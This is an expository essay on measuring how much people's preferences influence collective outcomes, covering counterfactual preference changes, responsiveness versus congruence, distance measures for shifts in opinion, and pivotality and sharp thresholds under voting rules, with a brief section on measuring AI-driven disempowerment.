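# Choosing the size, range and time horizon of counterfactual preference changes when measuring human influence

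## What it means to measure influence by changing preferences

People influence what their society does to the extent that the outcome depends on what they want. Nobody can observe this dependence directly, because at any one time people have only one set of wishes and their society does only one thing. Economists, political scientists and philosophers therefore use counterfactuals. They hold everything else fixed, change what people want, and work out whether the outcome would change. If the outcome would be the same whatever people wanted, they had no influence over it, even if they are pleased with it.

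An imagined replacement of this kind is called a counterfactual preference change. The influence measured in any particular society depends on how large the replacement is and how long one waits for a response, among other things.

### Profiles, rules and outcomes

Suppose that 1,001 people choose between policy A and policy B by majority vote, and that 601 favour A and 400 favour B. A preference profile is a complete list of what each person in a group wants, so here it has 1,001 entries. The outcome rule is the mapping from preferences and other factors to what the society does. For this group, the rule is simply to adopt the policy with more votes. A country's rule involves parties, courts, budgets and lobbying, and researchers can at best estimate parts of it.

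The outcome is F(P, Z), where P is the preference profile, Z is all the other factors and F is the rule. Measuring influence means replacing P with another profile P′ and comparing F(P′, Z) with F(P, Z). Responsiveness is how much the outcome changes when preferences change. Z has to stay the same in both cases. If people in the imagined world want lower taxes and the treasury has also gone bankrupt, nobody can tell which of the two changed the tax rate.

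Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, base a general theory of voting power on this kind of comparison. They compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome" that a given voter or institution could have brought about instead, and they treat power as the outcome's sensitivity to that participant.

This way of measuring influence rests on an account of causation that the philosopher David Lewis put forward in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, one event causally depends on another if it would occur if the other did, and would not occur if the other did not. Lewis later found this too crude. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) discusses a sergeant and a major who both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who will obey the senior officer in any conflict. The soldiers advance, and they would have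 done so if either officer had stayed silent, because the other gave the same order. If removing an order is the only test, neither officer made a difference. Changing the orders gives a different result. The soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

To measure the influence of a group that wants what a stronger party also wants, one has to ask what would have happened had the group wanted something else, rather than nothing in particular. Lewis likewise defined influence as a pattern in which the effect changes across a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the cause. He added that influence comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how many alterations one considers, how varied they are and how far they are from what actually happened. He did not say how to choose any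 of these.

Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued that preferences don't belong in the measurement of power, because power is an ability, like the solubility of salt, that a person has or lacks under the rules whatever anybody wants. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that what a person can bring about depends on what other people will do, which depends on what they want and what they think he wants. For example, what Muammar Gaddafi, then ruler of Libya, could buy abroad with his oil money depended heavily on what other governments believed he meant to do with it. The reply seems right wherever people anticipate one another, as they do in most of politics. Napel and Widgrén point out that their view does not make a person's power depend on how much he likes the result.

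### Getting what one wants without influencing it

Responsiveness is easy to confuse with congruence, which is how closely the outcome matches what people want, whatever the reason for the match. In *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (2025), the economist John Matsusaka separates the two with an example in which two governments both start with a minimum wage of $11. The first government's citizens want $10 and then $11, and their government does nothing. The second government's citizens want $8 and then $9, and their government raises the wage to $12. The first government now has exactly the policy its citizens want. The second moved dollar for dollar with opinion, but its policy is still $3 away from what its citizens want.

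Matsusaka cares about representation, meaning the match between policy and citizens' preferences, and concludes that the government that doesn't change its policy represents its citizens better. He then asks what responsiveness (in his work, the slope of a regression of legislators' votes on constituents' opinion) is supposed to capture if it is no guide to the match. Influence is a reasonable answer. The citizens who have the $11 wage did nothing to get it. Their wage was also $11 when they wanted $10, and the example gives no reason to think they would get $15 if they wanted that.

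A match can also arise by luck. Matsusaka points out that legislators who voted at random on a yes-or-no question would agree with the majority of their constituents half the time. Policy can also respond to opinion without matching it. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated opinion on 39 policies across the American states and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but agreed with the majority only half the time.

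According to Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* (2005), the political philosopher Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying adds to that probability. If Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will get its way more often, which on Barry's view makes it luckier but not more powerful. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed the idea further, used the term "systematic luck" for cases where the structure of society repeatedly gives a group what it wants.

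Lukes and Haglund object that when outcomes keep matching the same people's preferences, it can hardly be chance. They argue that owners of capital constrain politicians just by going about their business, without lobbying or even trying to, because a government's electoral prospects depend on how investors behave. Imagining a change in preferences is more useful here than looking for deliberate action. If ministers would write a different tax law when investors wanted one, then investors influence the law, even if none of them ever contacted a minister. Their other objection, that powerful people shape what everyone else wants, is much harder to answer this way, because the calculation treats preferences as people's own even when someone else has largely shaped them.

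Even if averaging congruence over many possible preference profiles cancels out luck, it measures how often a participant succeeds, not whether they have influence. Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues proposed such an index of power, based on the average distance between what a participant wants and what happens. Napel and Widgrén object with the example of a group of boys who decide by majority, on proposals from a leader, how to spend each afternoon. The leader's little brother may come along but has no say. Because he tends to like what his brother likes, the decisions can be closer on average to his wishes than to those of boys who vote. Changing only the little brother's preferences would not change what the group does, so he has no influence.

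A player's expected share can be very different from their influence. Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, describe two players dividing a cake. With probability 0.9, player 1 receives the whole cake and the game ends. Otherwise player 2 proposes a split, and since player 1 gets nothing by refusing, player 2 proposes to keep everything and player 1 accepts. Player 1's expected share is nine tenths, so the usual method, which equates bargaining power with expected share, gives player 1 nine tenths of the power. Görlach and Motz put player 1's power at zero, because the outcome would be the same even if player 1 wanted player 2 to have the whole cake. They accept that there are arguments for both figures, but zero is the right one for influence in the sense used here.

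Writers in this tradition also disagree about whose preferences to vary. Dowding holds a person's own preferences fixed while everyone else's change, and defines power as the probability that the person gets their way across all those worlds. Görlach and Motz instead vary the preferences of the player whose power they want to measure. Their approach is the natural one for measuring how much a whole population influences its society. The preferences of anyone outside that population, such as a foreign government, are then held fixed along with other factors.

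### Why adoption counts do not measure influence

Researchers have recently asked whether AI is eroding human influence. The easiest data to collect are on adoption, such as the share of code that AI writes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, argues that such data don't distinguish uses of AI that increase people's influence from uses that reduce it. Everyone could use AI to write all their code without losing influence in an important sense, and many would be glad of the help.

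Suppose AI writes 90 per cent of the code at two software firms. At the first, the engineers decide what the program should do, and when they change their minds the program changes. At the second, they approve whatever the AI produces. The adoption rate is the same at both firms, so we can only tell them apart by asking what would happen if the engineers wanted a different program. Low adoption doesn't show that people have influence either, since a firm can use no AI and still ignore what its staff want.

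For firms of the second sort, the post suggests a direct check: send reviewers cases they ought to reject and see whether they do. This resembles a counterfactual preference change, but it varies the case the reviewers see and leaves their preferences alone. It will also miss some failures, since a reply to the post notes that oversight can break down after a reviewer has spotted the problem, because the institution fears liability or reacts too slowly.

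A person's satisfaction also isn't enough to show that they have influence. Research by the AI developer Anthropic found that users tend to view potentially disempowering conversations with AI favourably at the time, but rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them.

Adoption may still contribute to a loss of human influence. In their thesis of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that societies have served human interests partly because they needed human participation, and that AI could remove this need. If they are right, rising adoption is a reason to measure influence. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) find no widely accepted metrics for doing so. They propose tracking decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice, and recording how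 small these groups become and how many of their members are human. In the vote between A and B, any 501 of the 1,001 people form such a coalition. Tracking these coalitions comes much closer to the outcome rule than counting AI-written code.

### Do the 1,001 people influence the outcome?

If people have more say under one voting arrangement than under another, their vote must count for something under the first, so a measure of influence should show that they have some. Whether a counterfactual preference change shows this depends on which change is used.

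Suppose 10 of A's 601 supporters had wanted B instead. A still wins, by 591 to 411 − 1... 

that is, by 591 votes to 410. On this test the group has no influence over the policy. Now suppose 200 of them had wanted B. B wins by 600 to 401, and the group has a great deal of influence. Neither the people nor the rule has changed between the two tests, only the size of the imagined change. Görlach and Motz make a similar complaint about Napel and Widgrén's measure, which rests on very small shifts in what a player wants. In one bargaining example a player whose wishes clearly shape the deal scores zero on it, because a slight shift in those wishes would leave the deal as it stands.

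The time of measurement matters in the same way. If the group votes every five years and the 200 change their minds a month after a vote, policy A will still be in force a year later, and anyone who measures then will find no response. After thirty years the group will have voted six more times, and if the 200 have kept their new view, B will have long since replaced A. The response horizon is the time allowed between the change in preferences and the measurement of the outcome. A longer horizon is not always better, because thirty years under policy A may themselves change what people want.

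Both tests so far moved people only between A and B. Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,001 came to want a policy C that wasn't on the ballot. They would not get it, so the group would look powerless, even though this change is far larger than the one that brought in B. Measured influence therefore also depends on the perturbation set, the range of alternative preference profiles we allow. Lewis ran into this problem with a fielder who catches a ball flying towards a high wall with a window behind it. Whether the catch kept the window whole depends on whether we count the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall, and Lewis thought people could be in a mood to count it or not.

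When a perturbation set contains more than one profile, the measured influence can depend on how the profiles are weighted. The outcome changes if 200 people move from A to B, but not if 200 move from B to A. Someone who gives the two possibilities equal weight will report less influence than someone who gives the first more weight because they believe opinion is drifting towards B.

Finally, it matters whether people's changes of mind are correlated. If each person's view shifts for private reasons, shifts towards A and towards B will largely cancel out and a net shift of 200 will be rare, but if everyone reads the same news, a shift of that size may be common. Görlach and Motz found that correlation can matter a great deal when they applied their measure to European Union lawmaking. The European Commission and the Council of Ministers usually want similar things, so either one's veto is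 redundant while the other holds firm. Each therefore appears weak when measured alone, and the European Parliament comes out strongest of the three, but the Commission and the Council together have far more influence than the Parliament.

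## How to measure the size of a change in collective preferences

Lewis wanted to count only alterations that are not too distant from what happened, which requires a way to measure distance. For the 1,001 voters, the obvious unit was one person switching from one policy to the other, so a change of 200 people was twenty times as large as a change of 10. Most preferences are harder to measure because people want a policy more or less strongly, may rank several options, and care about some issues far more than others. There are many ways to measure how far a population's preferences have moved, and which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure used.

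Political scientists face the same problem when they compare the public's preferences with those of politicians. Shim and Gherghina (2020), in *Measuring the mass-elite preference congruence*, found no consensus on how to make the comparison. Most of the measures used in that research can also measure a change in collective preferences, since comparing two groups takes the same arithmetic as comparing one group before and after a change.

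### Distances on a single scale

Suppose each person scores a policy from 0 to 10 and supports it if the score is above 5. At the start, 60% of people are at 6 and 40% are at 4, so a majority supports the policy and the mean score is 5.2. One possible change moves everyone up by one point, and another moves 11% of the population from 6 to 4.

The shift in the mean is the average score after the change minus the average score before it. It is 1 if everyone moves up a point and −0.22 if the 11% move, so by this measure the general rise is more than four times as large. But the general rise doesn't change any votes, because the people at 4 only get to 5. Moving the 11% cuts support to 49%, so the side that was ahead loses its majority.

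The mean can stay the same while a public splits in two, because opposite movements cancel out. The mean also depends on how the researcher scores the answers. Surveys often offer answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and Kunievsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Age at Arrival* that coding these as 1 to 5 is arbitrary. Another coding weights the same answers differently and can produce a different gap between means.

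Counting the share of people who change sides avoids the scoring problem. If sᵢ is 1 when person i supports the policy and 0 otherwise, the share is (1/n) Σ |s′ᵢ − sᵢ|, where n is the number of people and the prime marks the value after the change. The share is 0 for the general rise and 0.11 for the other change. Researchers need to follow the same people to calculate it. If 11% move from 6 to 4 while another 11% move from 4 to 6, then 22% have changed sides, but two separate polls would both show 60% support. These offsetting switches don't affect a simple majority vote, but they can matter a great deal under an outcome rule that gives some people, such as voters in marginal districts, more weight.

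Total variation distance uses only the share of people giving each answer. If p(a) is the share giving answer a before the change and q(a) is the share afterwards, the distance is ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|. It runs from 0, when the two sets of shares are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Kunievsky used it to compare the views of immigrants and UK-born people on gender roles, and found distances between 0.047 and 0.148 on four survey questions. At least 5% to 15% of the immigrants, depending on the question, would have to change their answers for the two groups to match. The distance is also the largest gap in average scores that any scoring of the answers from 0 to 1 could produce.

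However, total variation doesn't depend on how far people move. It is 0.11 when 11% of people go from 6 to 4, and would still be 0.11 if they went from 6 to 0. It is 1, the maximum, when everyone rises by a point, because nobody is at 4 or 6 any longer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares language models' answers to opinion surveys with people's, therefore reports a second distance that takes the order of the answers into account. Kunievsky mentions another remedy, allowing only scorings that rise along the scale. The largest possible gap is then the Kolmogorov distance, the biggest difference between the two cumulative shares. When everyone rises by a point, it is 0.6, because 60% of people are now above 6 and nobody was before.

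The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. If Tᵢⱼ is the share of people moved from score xᵢ to score xⱼ, the distance is the smallest possible value of Σ Tᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|. It is 1 for the general rise (everyone moves one point) and 0.22 for the other change (11% of people move two points). *A New Measure of Congruence* (Lupu, Selios and Warner, 2017) brought the distance into political science to compare voters with elected politicians, and found that using it had important implications for conclusions about electoral systems and Latin American democracies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation if every move counts as 1 regardless of its length.

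Three more changes from the same starting point show how far these measures can come apart.

| Change | Mean shift | Share changing sides | Total variation | Wasserstein | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone up one point | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Everyone down one point | −1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 11% of people from 6 to 4 | −0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 49% |
| 5% of people from 6 to 0 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 55% |
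| Those at 6 to 8, those at 4 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 60% |

Moving everyone up and moving everyone down are equally large changes by total variation and by Wasserstein distance, although support stays at 60% when everyone moves up and falls to zero when everyone moves down. Neither distance has a direction, so the direction has to be recorded separately. Moving 5% of people from 6 to 0 is a smaller change than moving 11% from 6 to 4 by total variation, but a larger one by Wasserstein distance. When the two camps move apart, the mean doesn't change, but the Wasserstein distance is the largest in the table.

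The Wasserstein distance treats a step from 5 to 6 as equal to a step from 8 to 9, which may not match how people use the scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution because survey answers can have a meaningful order without being evenly spaced.

The distance is also too large, on average, when researchers estimate it from polls of a public whose opinions haven't changed. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, explains that errors in a difference of means can be positive or negative, so they cancel out over many samples. A distance is never negative, so every random discrepancy adds to it. In the example above, two polls of 1,000 people each would show an average distance of about 0.035 even if nobody had changed their mind. With 100 people in each poll, it would be about 0.11, half the size of the change that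 flipped the majority. The bias grows when researchers compare opinion on many issues at once. Hung suggests that it may have inflated a result of Lupu and colleagues, who found that economic development reduced congruence when they combined seven issues but not when they used a single dimension.

Hung's remedy is to pool the two samples, shuffle the labels that say which sample each person came from, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. This gives the range of distances that chance alone would produce, which can be compared with the observed distance. The comparison matters for measuring influence because overstating the change in preferences makes the society look less responsive than it is. Hung warns that subtracting the average chance distance from the observed distance doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the true distance.

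### Rankings

When people rank options instead of scoring them, the usual measure of change is the Kendall tau distance, or swap distance, which is the number of pairs of options that are in opposite orders in the two rankings. Changing A, B, C to B, A, C reverses one pair, while changing it to C, B, A reverses all three. With m options, the maximum distance is m(m − 1)/2.

One can compare whole preference profiles by adding up the distances between each person's old and new rankings. *How Similar Are Two Elections?* (Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues, 2026) starts from this approach and extends it to unrelated elections with different voters and candidates. Its measures match voters across the two elections and rename candidates to make the total distance as small as possible. Renaming would be a mistake in a measure of influence, because if a unanimous public reversed its ranking of A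 and B, swapping the names would bring the distance to zero even though everyone had changed their mind.

A swap counts the same wherever it happens in the ranking. *Quantifying consensus of rankings based on q-support patterns* (2019) argues that this is unsuitable when the top places matter much more than the bottom ones, as they often do. If people vote only for their favourite, swapping first and second place changes a vote, but swapping ninth and tenth does not. One fix is to weight the ranks differently, as *Mixtures of weighted distance-based models for ranking data* (2012) does in an analysis of how people rank political goals.

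The number of options matters too. A single swap is a third of the maximum distance with three options, but only one forty-fifth with ten. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) shows how easily this can mislead researchers. The Mallows model is a standard way to generate random rankings around a central one, with a dispersion parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how far they stray from it. Many researchers have kept this parameter fixed while varying the number of options, presumably assuming that the variation in opinion would stay about the same. By the formula in the paper, a setting of 0.5 reverses 30% of pairs on average with three options and 16% with ten, and the share keeps falling towards zero as options are added. A researcher who tests a voting system this way is therefore using smaller and smaller changes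 in preferences, relative to the maximum distance.

It is also a mistake to measure the change on the group's collective ranking instead of on its members' rankings, because the collective ranking depends on both what people want and the rule that combines their preferences. A Kemeny ranking, for instance, is the collective ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the members' rankings. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) proves that when the public is almost evenly split on each pair of options, a tiny error in the estimated shares can reverse the whole collective ranking.

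Kendall's tau is also the name of a correlation, which can cause confusion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses the correlation to study how deliberation changes opinion, by checking whether people who ranked higher than others on a question before a discussion still do afterwards. If everyone moved up a point, their order would stay the same and the correlation would show no change.

### Log-odds and past changes

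A ten-point rise in support may not be an equally large change at every starting level. Support can rise ten points from 50%, for example, but not from 95%. An alternative to percentage points is the log-odds of support, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share in favour. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 60% they are 1.5 to 1, so the log-odds rise by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and the same increase in log-odds raises them to 13.5 to 1, which is a share of 93.1%. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is therefore the same size as a rise from 90% to about 93%.

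On the log-odds scale, a rise in support from 50% to 60% is about as large as a rise from 90% to 93%. The reason for treating them as equal is that people who are nearly unanimous may be hard to move further. Suppose that everyone has some underlying degree of favour towards a policy, that these degrees follow a bell-shaped curve called a logistic distribution, and that people say yes when theirs is above zero. A uniform shift in favour that moves one public from 50% to 60% would then move another from 90% to about 93%. The change in log-odds measures the size of that shift. Martin Gilens, a political scientist who studies whose opinions American policy follows, used log-odds for this kind of comparison.

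Whether the change in log-odds is the right thing to measure depends on the question. A rise from 90% to 93% is about the same change in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 60%, but in a referendum it adds three supporters per hundred people instead of ten. Log-odds also exaggerate polling errors when support is near 0 or 100%. The step from 98% to 99% is about 0.70 in log-odds, larger than the rise from 50% to 60%, yet a single point is well within the error of most polls. At exactly 0 or 100% the log-odds are infinite.

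Another option is to divide a change by the standard deviation of past changes over the same length of time. If support for the death penalty typically moves by one point a year and support for a military intervention by five, then a five-point shift within a year would be extraordinary on the death penalty and routine on the intervention. Only this measure shows how surprising a change would be. But it depends on which past years one includes, and polling error inflates the standard deviation. Two polls of 1,000 people with no real change between them differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, more than the entire yearly movement assumed here for the death penalty. A surprising change also needn't be important, since any movement will look huge if opinion on an issue has barely changed for decades.

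### Intensity and salience

A headcount records which side people are on, but not how strongly they hold their view (intensity) or how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues (salience). The general rise on the 0–10 scale could be purely a change in intensity, with supporters keener, opponents less firmly opposed and nobody switching sides, in which case a headcount would show no change.

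Salience has to be measured separately, because we can know a person's exact position on a policy without knowing whether they would do anything to support it. The traditional method is to ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, but if 30% name housing, it doesn't follow that the public wants lawmakers to spend 30% of their time on it. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) used a finer method. Its survey gave people 20 imaginary tokens, worth $100,000 each, to spend on lobbying for their position in 14 policy areas, with no more than 10 tokens in any one area.

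With answers like these, we can measure a change in salience using the distances above. Someone who moves four of their 20 tokens from trade to healthcare has changed their allocation by a total variation of 0.2. But everyone has to spend all 20 tokens, so a person who barely cares about politics looks just as engaged as an activist.

Leaving salience out can badly distort a measure of influence. Suppose that, of every 100 people, 60 favour a new airport and 40 oppose it, and each puts one token into lobbying. Supporters outspend opponents by 60 tokens to 40. If the opponents come to care more and put in three tokens each, they outspend the supporters by 120 to 60, and a government that responds to lobbying may well cancel the airport. Nobody's position has changed, so a measure based only on positions would show no change in preferences, and a researcher who relied on it would have to conclude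 that the cancellation had nothing to do with what people want.

### Response per unit of what?

Measuring influence as the change in outcome per unit of change in preferences is meaningful only if the unit is stated, because the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose that support for flood defences rises from 50% to 60% in one country, Northland, and the government increases spending on them by 10%. In Southland, support rises from 90% to 95% and spending goes up by 8%. Per percentage point of support, spending rose by 1% in Northland and by 1.6% in Southland, so Southland's government looks more responsive. In log-odds, however, support rose by 0.41 in Northland and by 0.75 in Southland. Spending rose by about 25% per unit of log-odds in Northland and 11% in Southland, so Northland's government looks more than twice as responsive.

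Changing a survey's scale changes responsiveness per point even if preferences stay the same. If the survey runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, every mean shift and Wasserstein distance becomes ten times as large, so responsiveness per point falls to a tenth. Total variation and log-odds are unaffected.

Total variation is the sensible measure for choices among options with no natural order, such as which of five cities should host a new university, because no option is nearer to another in any agreed sense. The Wasserstein distance, together with the direction of the shift, is better for quantities such as tax rates and spending levels, where it matters whether people want a little more or a lot more. The swap distance suits rankings, with extra weight on the top places if only those affect the result. Log-odds help to compare issues that start from very different levels of support, and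 past changes help to judge whether an imagined change is far-fetched.

For a yes-or-no vote, the share of people who change sides comes closest to what decides the result. It also explains why small changes in preferences often have no effect, since too few people change sides. But as a unit for comparing different systems, it builds the voting rule into the measure of what people want. By that measure, the general rise on the 0–10 scale has size zero because no one changes sides, so a government that ignored it could never count as unresponsive. If everyone in a country wants something more than before and the government takes no notice, that should count as evidence about their influence. It can count only if the unit describes the change in people's wishes without assuming how the government will add them up.

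## Small changes: why they can show no response under majority and threshold rules

After choosing a unit, a researcher has to decide how large a change to imagine. One option is the smallest change possible. Local sensitivity is the response of an outcome to a very small change around people's actual preferences, usually expressed as a derivative. If x measures what people want, such as the average tax rate they prefer, and F(x) is the outcome, then the local sensitivity at x is the value that (F(x + h) − F(x)) / h approaches as the change h shrinks towards zero.

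Derivatives are attractive because they need no assumptions about preferences far from current ones. A researcher doesn't have to guess what a parliament would do if nine in ten people wanted to abolish income tax, or how likely they are to want that. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, describe the trade-off for computer models. Global methods, such as variance-based measures, generally require a probability distribution over the whole range of inputs. Local methods don't, but they describe only the point where the researcher takes the derivative.

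Under some outcome rules, measuring the effect of a small change at one starting point is enough to predict the effect of a large one. Suppose a town of 1,001 people sets its library budget at the average of what residents want. If everybody wants £1 more, the budget goes up by £1, whether it starts at £20,000 or £200,000, so the derivative of the budget with respect to a shift in everyone's preferences is 1 everywhere.

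### Majorities, supermajorities, quorums and medians

Outcomes under voting rules rarely change smoothly. In the earlier example, 601 of the 1,001 voters favour policy A. B wins if A has 500 supporters or fewer, and A wins if it has 501 or more. The smallest possible change is one person switching sides, which does not affect the outcome when A has 601 supporters. Local sensitivity is therefore zero there, as it is at 300 and at 1,001. Yet if 101 of A's supporters switch, B wins by 501 to 500. When A has only 501 supporters, one person switching is enough to change the outcome.

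A supermajority rule changes the number of votes at which the outcome switches. If A needs two thirds of the votes, it needs 668, so it fails with 601. One more supporter would not change the outcome, because A is 67 votes short.

A quorum adds a second jump, at which weaker opposition can defeat a measure. Suppose a vote is valid only if at least 501 people take part, and that 510 do, with 440 in favour and 70 against. The measure passes. It would still pass if nine opponents no longer cared enough to vote, but if ten did not, turnout would be 500 and the measure would fail.

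Outcomes on a scale can be just as unresponsive to small changes. In a standard model of elections, parties that compete on a single issue adopt the position of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. Suppose 400 people want a tax rate of 20%, 201 want 30% and 400 want 40%. The median is 30%, and no one person can move it by changing their mind, whether by a little or a lot. Even if all 400 people who want 40% came to want 90%, the rate would stay at 30%. It would rise only if at least 101 of the people who now want 30% or less came to want more than 30%.

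But if everyone wants one point more, the rate rises by one point. The response to a small change is therefore 0 if one person's preference changes and 1 if everyone's does, so the 1,001 individual responses don't add up to the group's response. They do add up for the library budget, because each resident who wants £1 more raises it by 1/1,001 of a pound.

### Replacing votes with probabilities

One way to get a useful derivative from a rule with a jump is to smooth it by treating each person's view as random. If each of the 1,001 people supports A with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that A wins, f(p), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as p does, so it has a derivative at every point.

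The size of that derivative depends on how often a single vote decides the result. A rule for deciding a yes-or-no vote is a Boolean function, which turns a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls a voter pivotal if flipping that vote alone would flip the result, and defines the voter's influence as the share of possible lists of votes in which the voter is pivotal. When p is 0.5, this share is the probability of being pivotal, because every list is equally likely. For other values of p, influence in this technical sense is still the probability of being pivotal.

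Under majority rule, a voter is pivotal only if the other 1,000 people split 500 to 500. If each of them independently supports A with probability p, the chance of this is C(1000, 500) × p⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, where C(1000, 500) is the number of ways to choose which 500 people support A. At p = 0.5 this is about 1 in 40. At p = 0.6 each even split is far less likely, and the chance drops to about 3 in 100 billion.

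Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, define a voter's power in much the same way, as the difference one vote makes to a side's chance of winning while the other votes stay the same. They connect it to the responsiveness of an electoral system. They reject independent coin flips as a model of voting because real elections are much less close than that model implies.

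The Russo–Margulis formula links these individual chances to the derivative. If Iᵢ is the probability that voter i is pivotal, then

f′(p) = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ.

Each person draws a random number between 0 and 1 and supports A if it is below p. Raising p by a tiny amount h converts the people whose numbers lie between p and p + h, so each person has a chance h of converting. When h is small enough, the chance that two people convert together is negligible. A single convert changes the result only if pivotal, so A's chance of winning rises by h times the sum of each person's probability of being pivotal. This formula requires a monotone rule, meaning that an extra supporter can never turn a win into a loss.

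The sum is also the average number of pivotal people, which *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) studies. For the 1,001 voters at p = 0.5, the average is about 25. About one time in twenty, the vote splits 501 to 500 and all 501 people on the winning side are pivotal, and the rest of the time nobody is.

| Probability that each person supports A | Chance that A wins | Chance that one vote decides | Derivative f′(p) |
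|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.025 | 25 |
| 0.52 | 90% | 0.011 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 99.9% | 0.00017 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | almost 100% | 3 in 100 billion | 3 in 100 million |

The smoothed derivative is informative near an even split. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 lifts A's chance of winning from 50% to about 74%, close to the 25-point rise the derivative predicts. At p = 0.60, the derivative is still positive but practically zero.

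Comparisons between rules depend just as much on where one takes the derivative. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) states, as an exercise for readers to prove, that majority rule has the largest total influence of any monotone rule at p = 0.5.

At p = 0.6, the chance that one vote decides is about 2 in a million under the two-thirds rule, more than 50,000 times the chance under simple majority, because 0.6 is closer to two thirds than to a half. A researcher who compared the two derivatives would conclude that the two-thirds rule is far more responsive, even though A would almost always lose under it.

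### Sharp thresholds

Smoothing gets less useful as the number of voters grows. With 1,001 people, A's chance of winning climbs from 5% to 95% as p goes from about 47.4% to 52.6%. With a million people, the same climb happens between about 49.92% and 50.08%, and the curve is nearly flat outside that band. Mathematicians say a rule has a sharp threshold if the band's width shrinks to zero as the number of voters increases. Duminil-Copin (2018), in *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics*, treats this as the finite counterpart of a phase transition, such as the change from liquid to solid.

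The Russo–Margulis formula helps explain why thresholds become sharp. If the sum of the pivotal probabilities is always at least C × f(p) × (1 − f(p)) for some large C, then the log-odds of A winning rise by at least C per unit of p. As a result, f goes from near 0 to near 1 within a band of width at most proportional to 1/C. For monotone rules in which every voter has the same role, C grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of voters.

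Ehud Friedgut and Gil Kalai proved a limit of this kind for choices between two options. Lepsveridze and Lin (2025), in *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions*, proved that the same rate holds with more than two options and that no better rate holds for all such rules. Going from a thousand voters to a million only halves this limit on the band's width, whereas under majority rule the band itself becomes about 30 times narrower.

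Duminil-Copin remarks that rules without a sharp threshold essentially depend on a limited number of votes. The extreme case is a dictatorship, where one person's vote decides the outcome. A's chance of winning is then p, and the derivative is 1 at every point. At p = 0.6, that is about 29 million times the derivative under majority rule, because a dictator whose opinion follows the general trend passes every small shift on to the outcome. This larger derivative is not evidence that the public has more influence under a dictator.

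A steep derivative at one point doesn't guarantee a sharp threshold either. Suppose two leaders decide whenever they agree, and the other 999 people vote only when the leaders disagree. The derivative at p = 0.5 is about 14, but A still wins about 20% of the time at p = 0.45, and p has to fall to about 0.22 before A's chance drops below 5%.

### Larger steps, margins and whole curves

Researchers can also keep the original rule and use a larger change in preferences. A finite difference is the change in the outcome divided by a change in preferences of some stated size, such as one percentage point. Linzer (2012) uses the results of a single election to estimate a measure of this sort, the swing ratio, for parties in multiparty systems. The swing ratio is the percentage change in a party's seats that goes with a 1% change in its votes.

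The result of a finite difference can depend on the size of the step. Suppose a party has 41%, 47.5%, 49.5%, 54% and 58% of the vote in five two-party districts, so it holds two seats. If it gains one point in every district, it wins a third seat, and its share of seats rises by 20 percentage points for one point of the vote. A two-point gain also brings one seat, so the ratio is 10. A three-point gain brings two seats, for a ratio of about 13. If the party loses one point in every district, it keeps both its seats, so the ratio is zero.

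The margin avoids this choice because it is the smallest change in preferences that would alter the outcome. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of voters whose rankings would have to change to change the result. The paper uses it to work out when officials can add random noise to a count to protect voters' privacy and still announce the right winner. For the 1,001 voters, the margin is 101 when A has 601 supporters and 1 when A has 501. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) treats a large margin as a sign of a robust result. For influence, a large margin means that many people would have to change their minds before the outcome changed.

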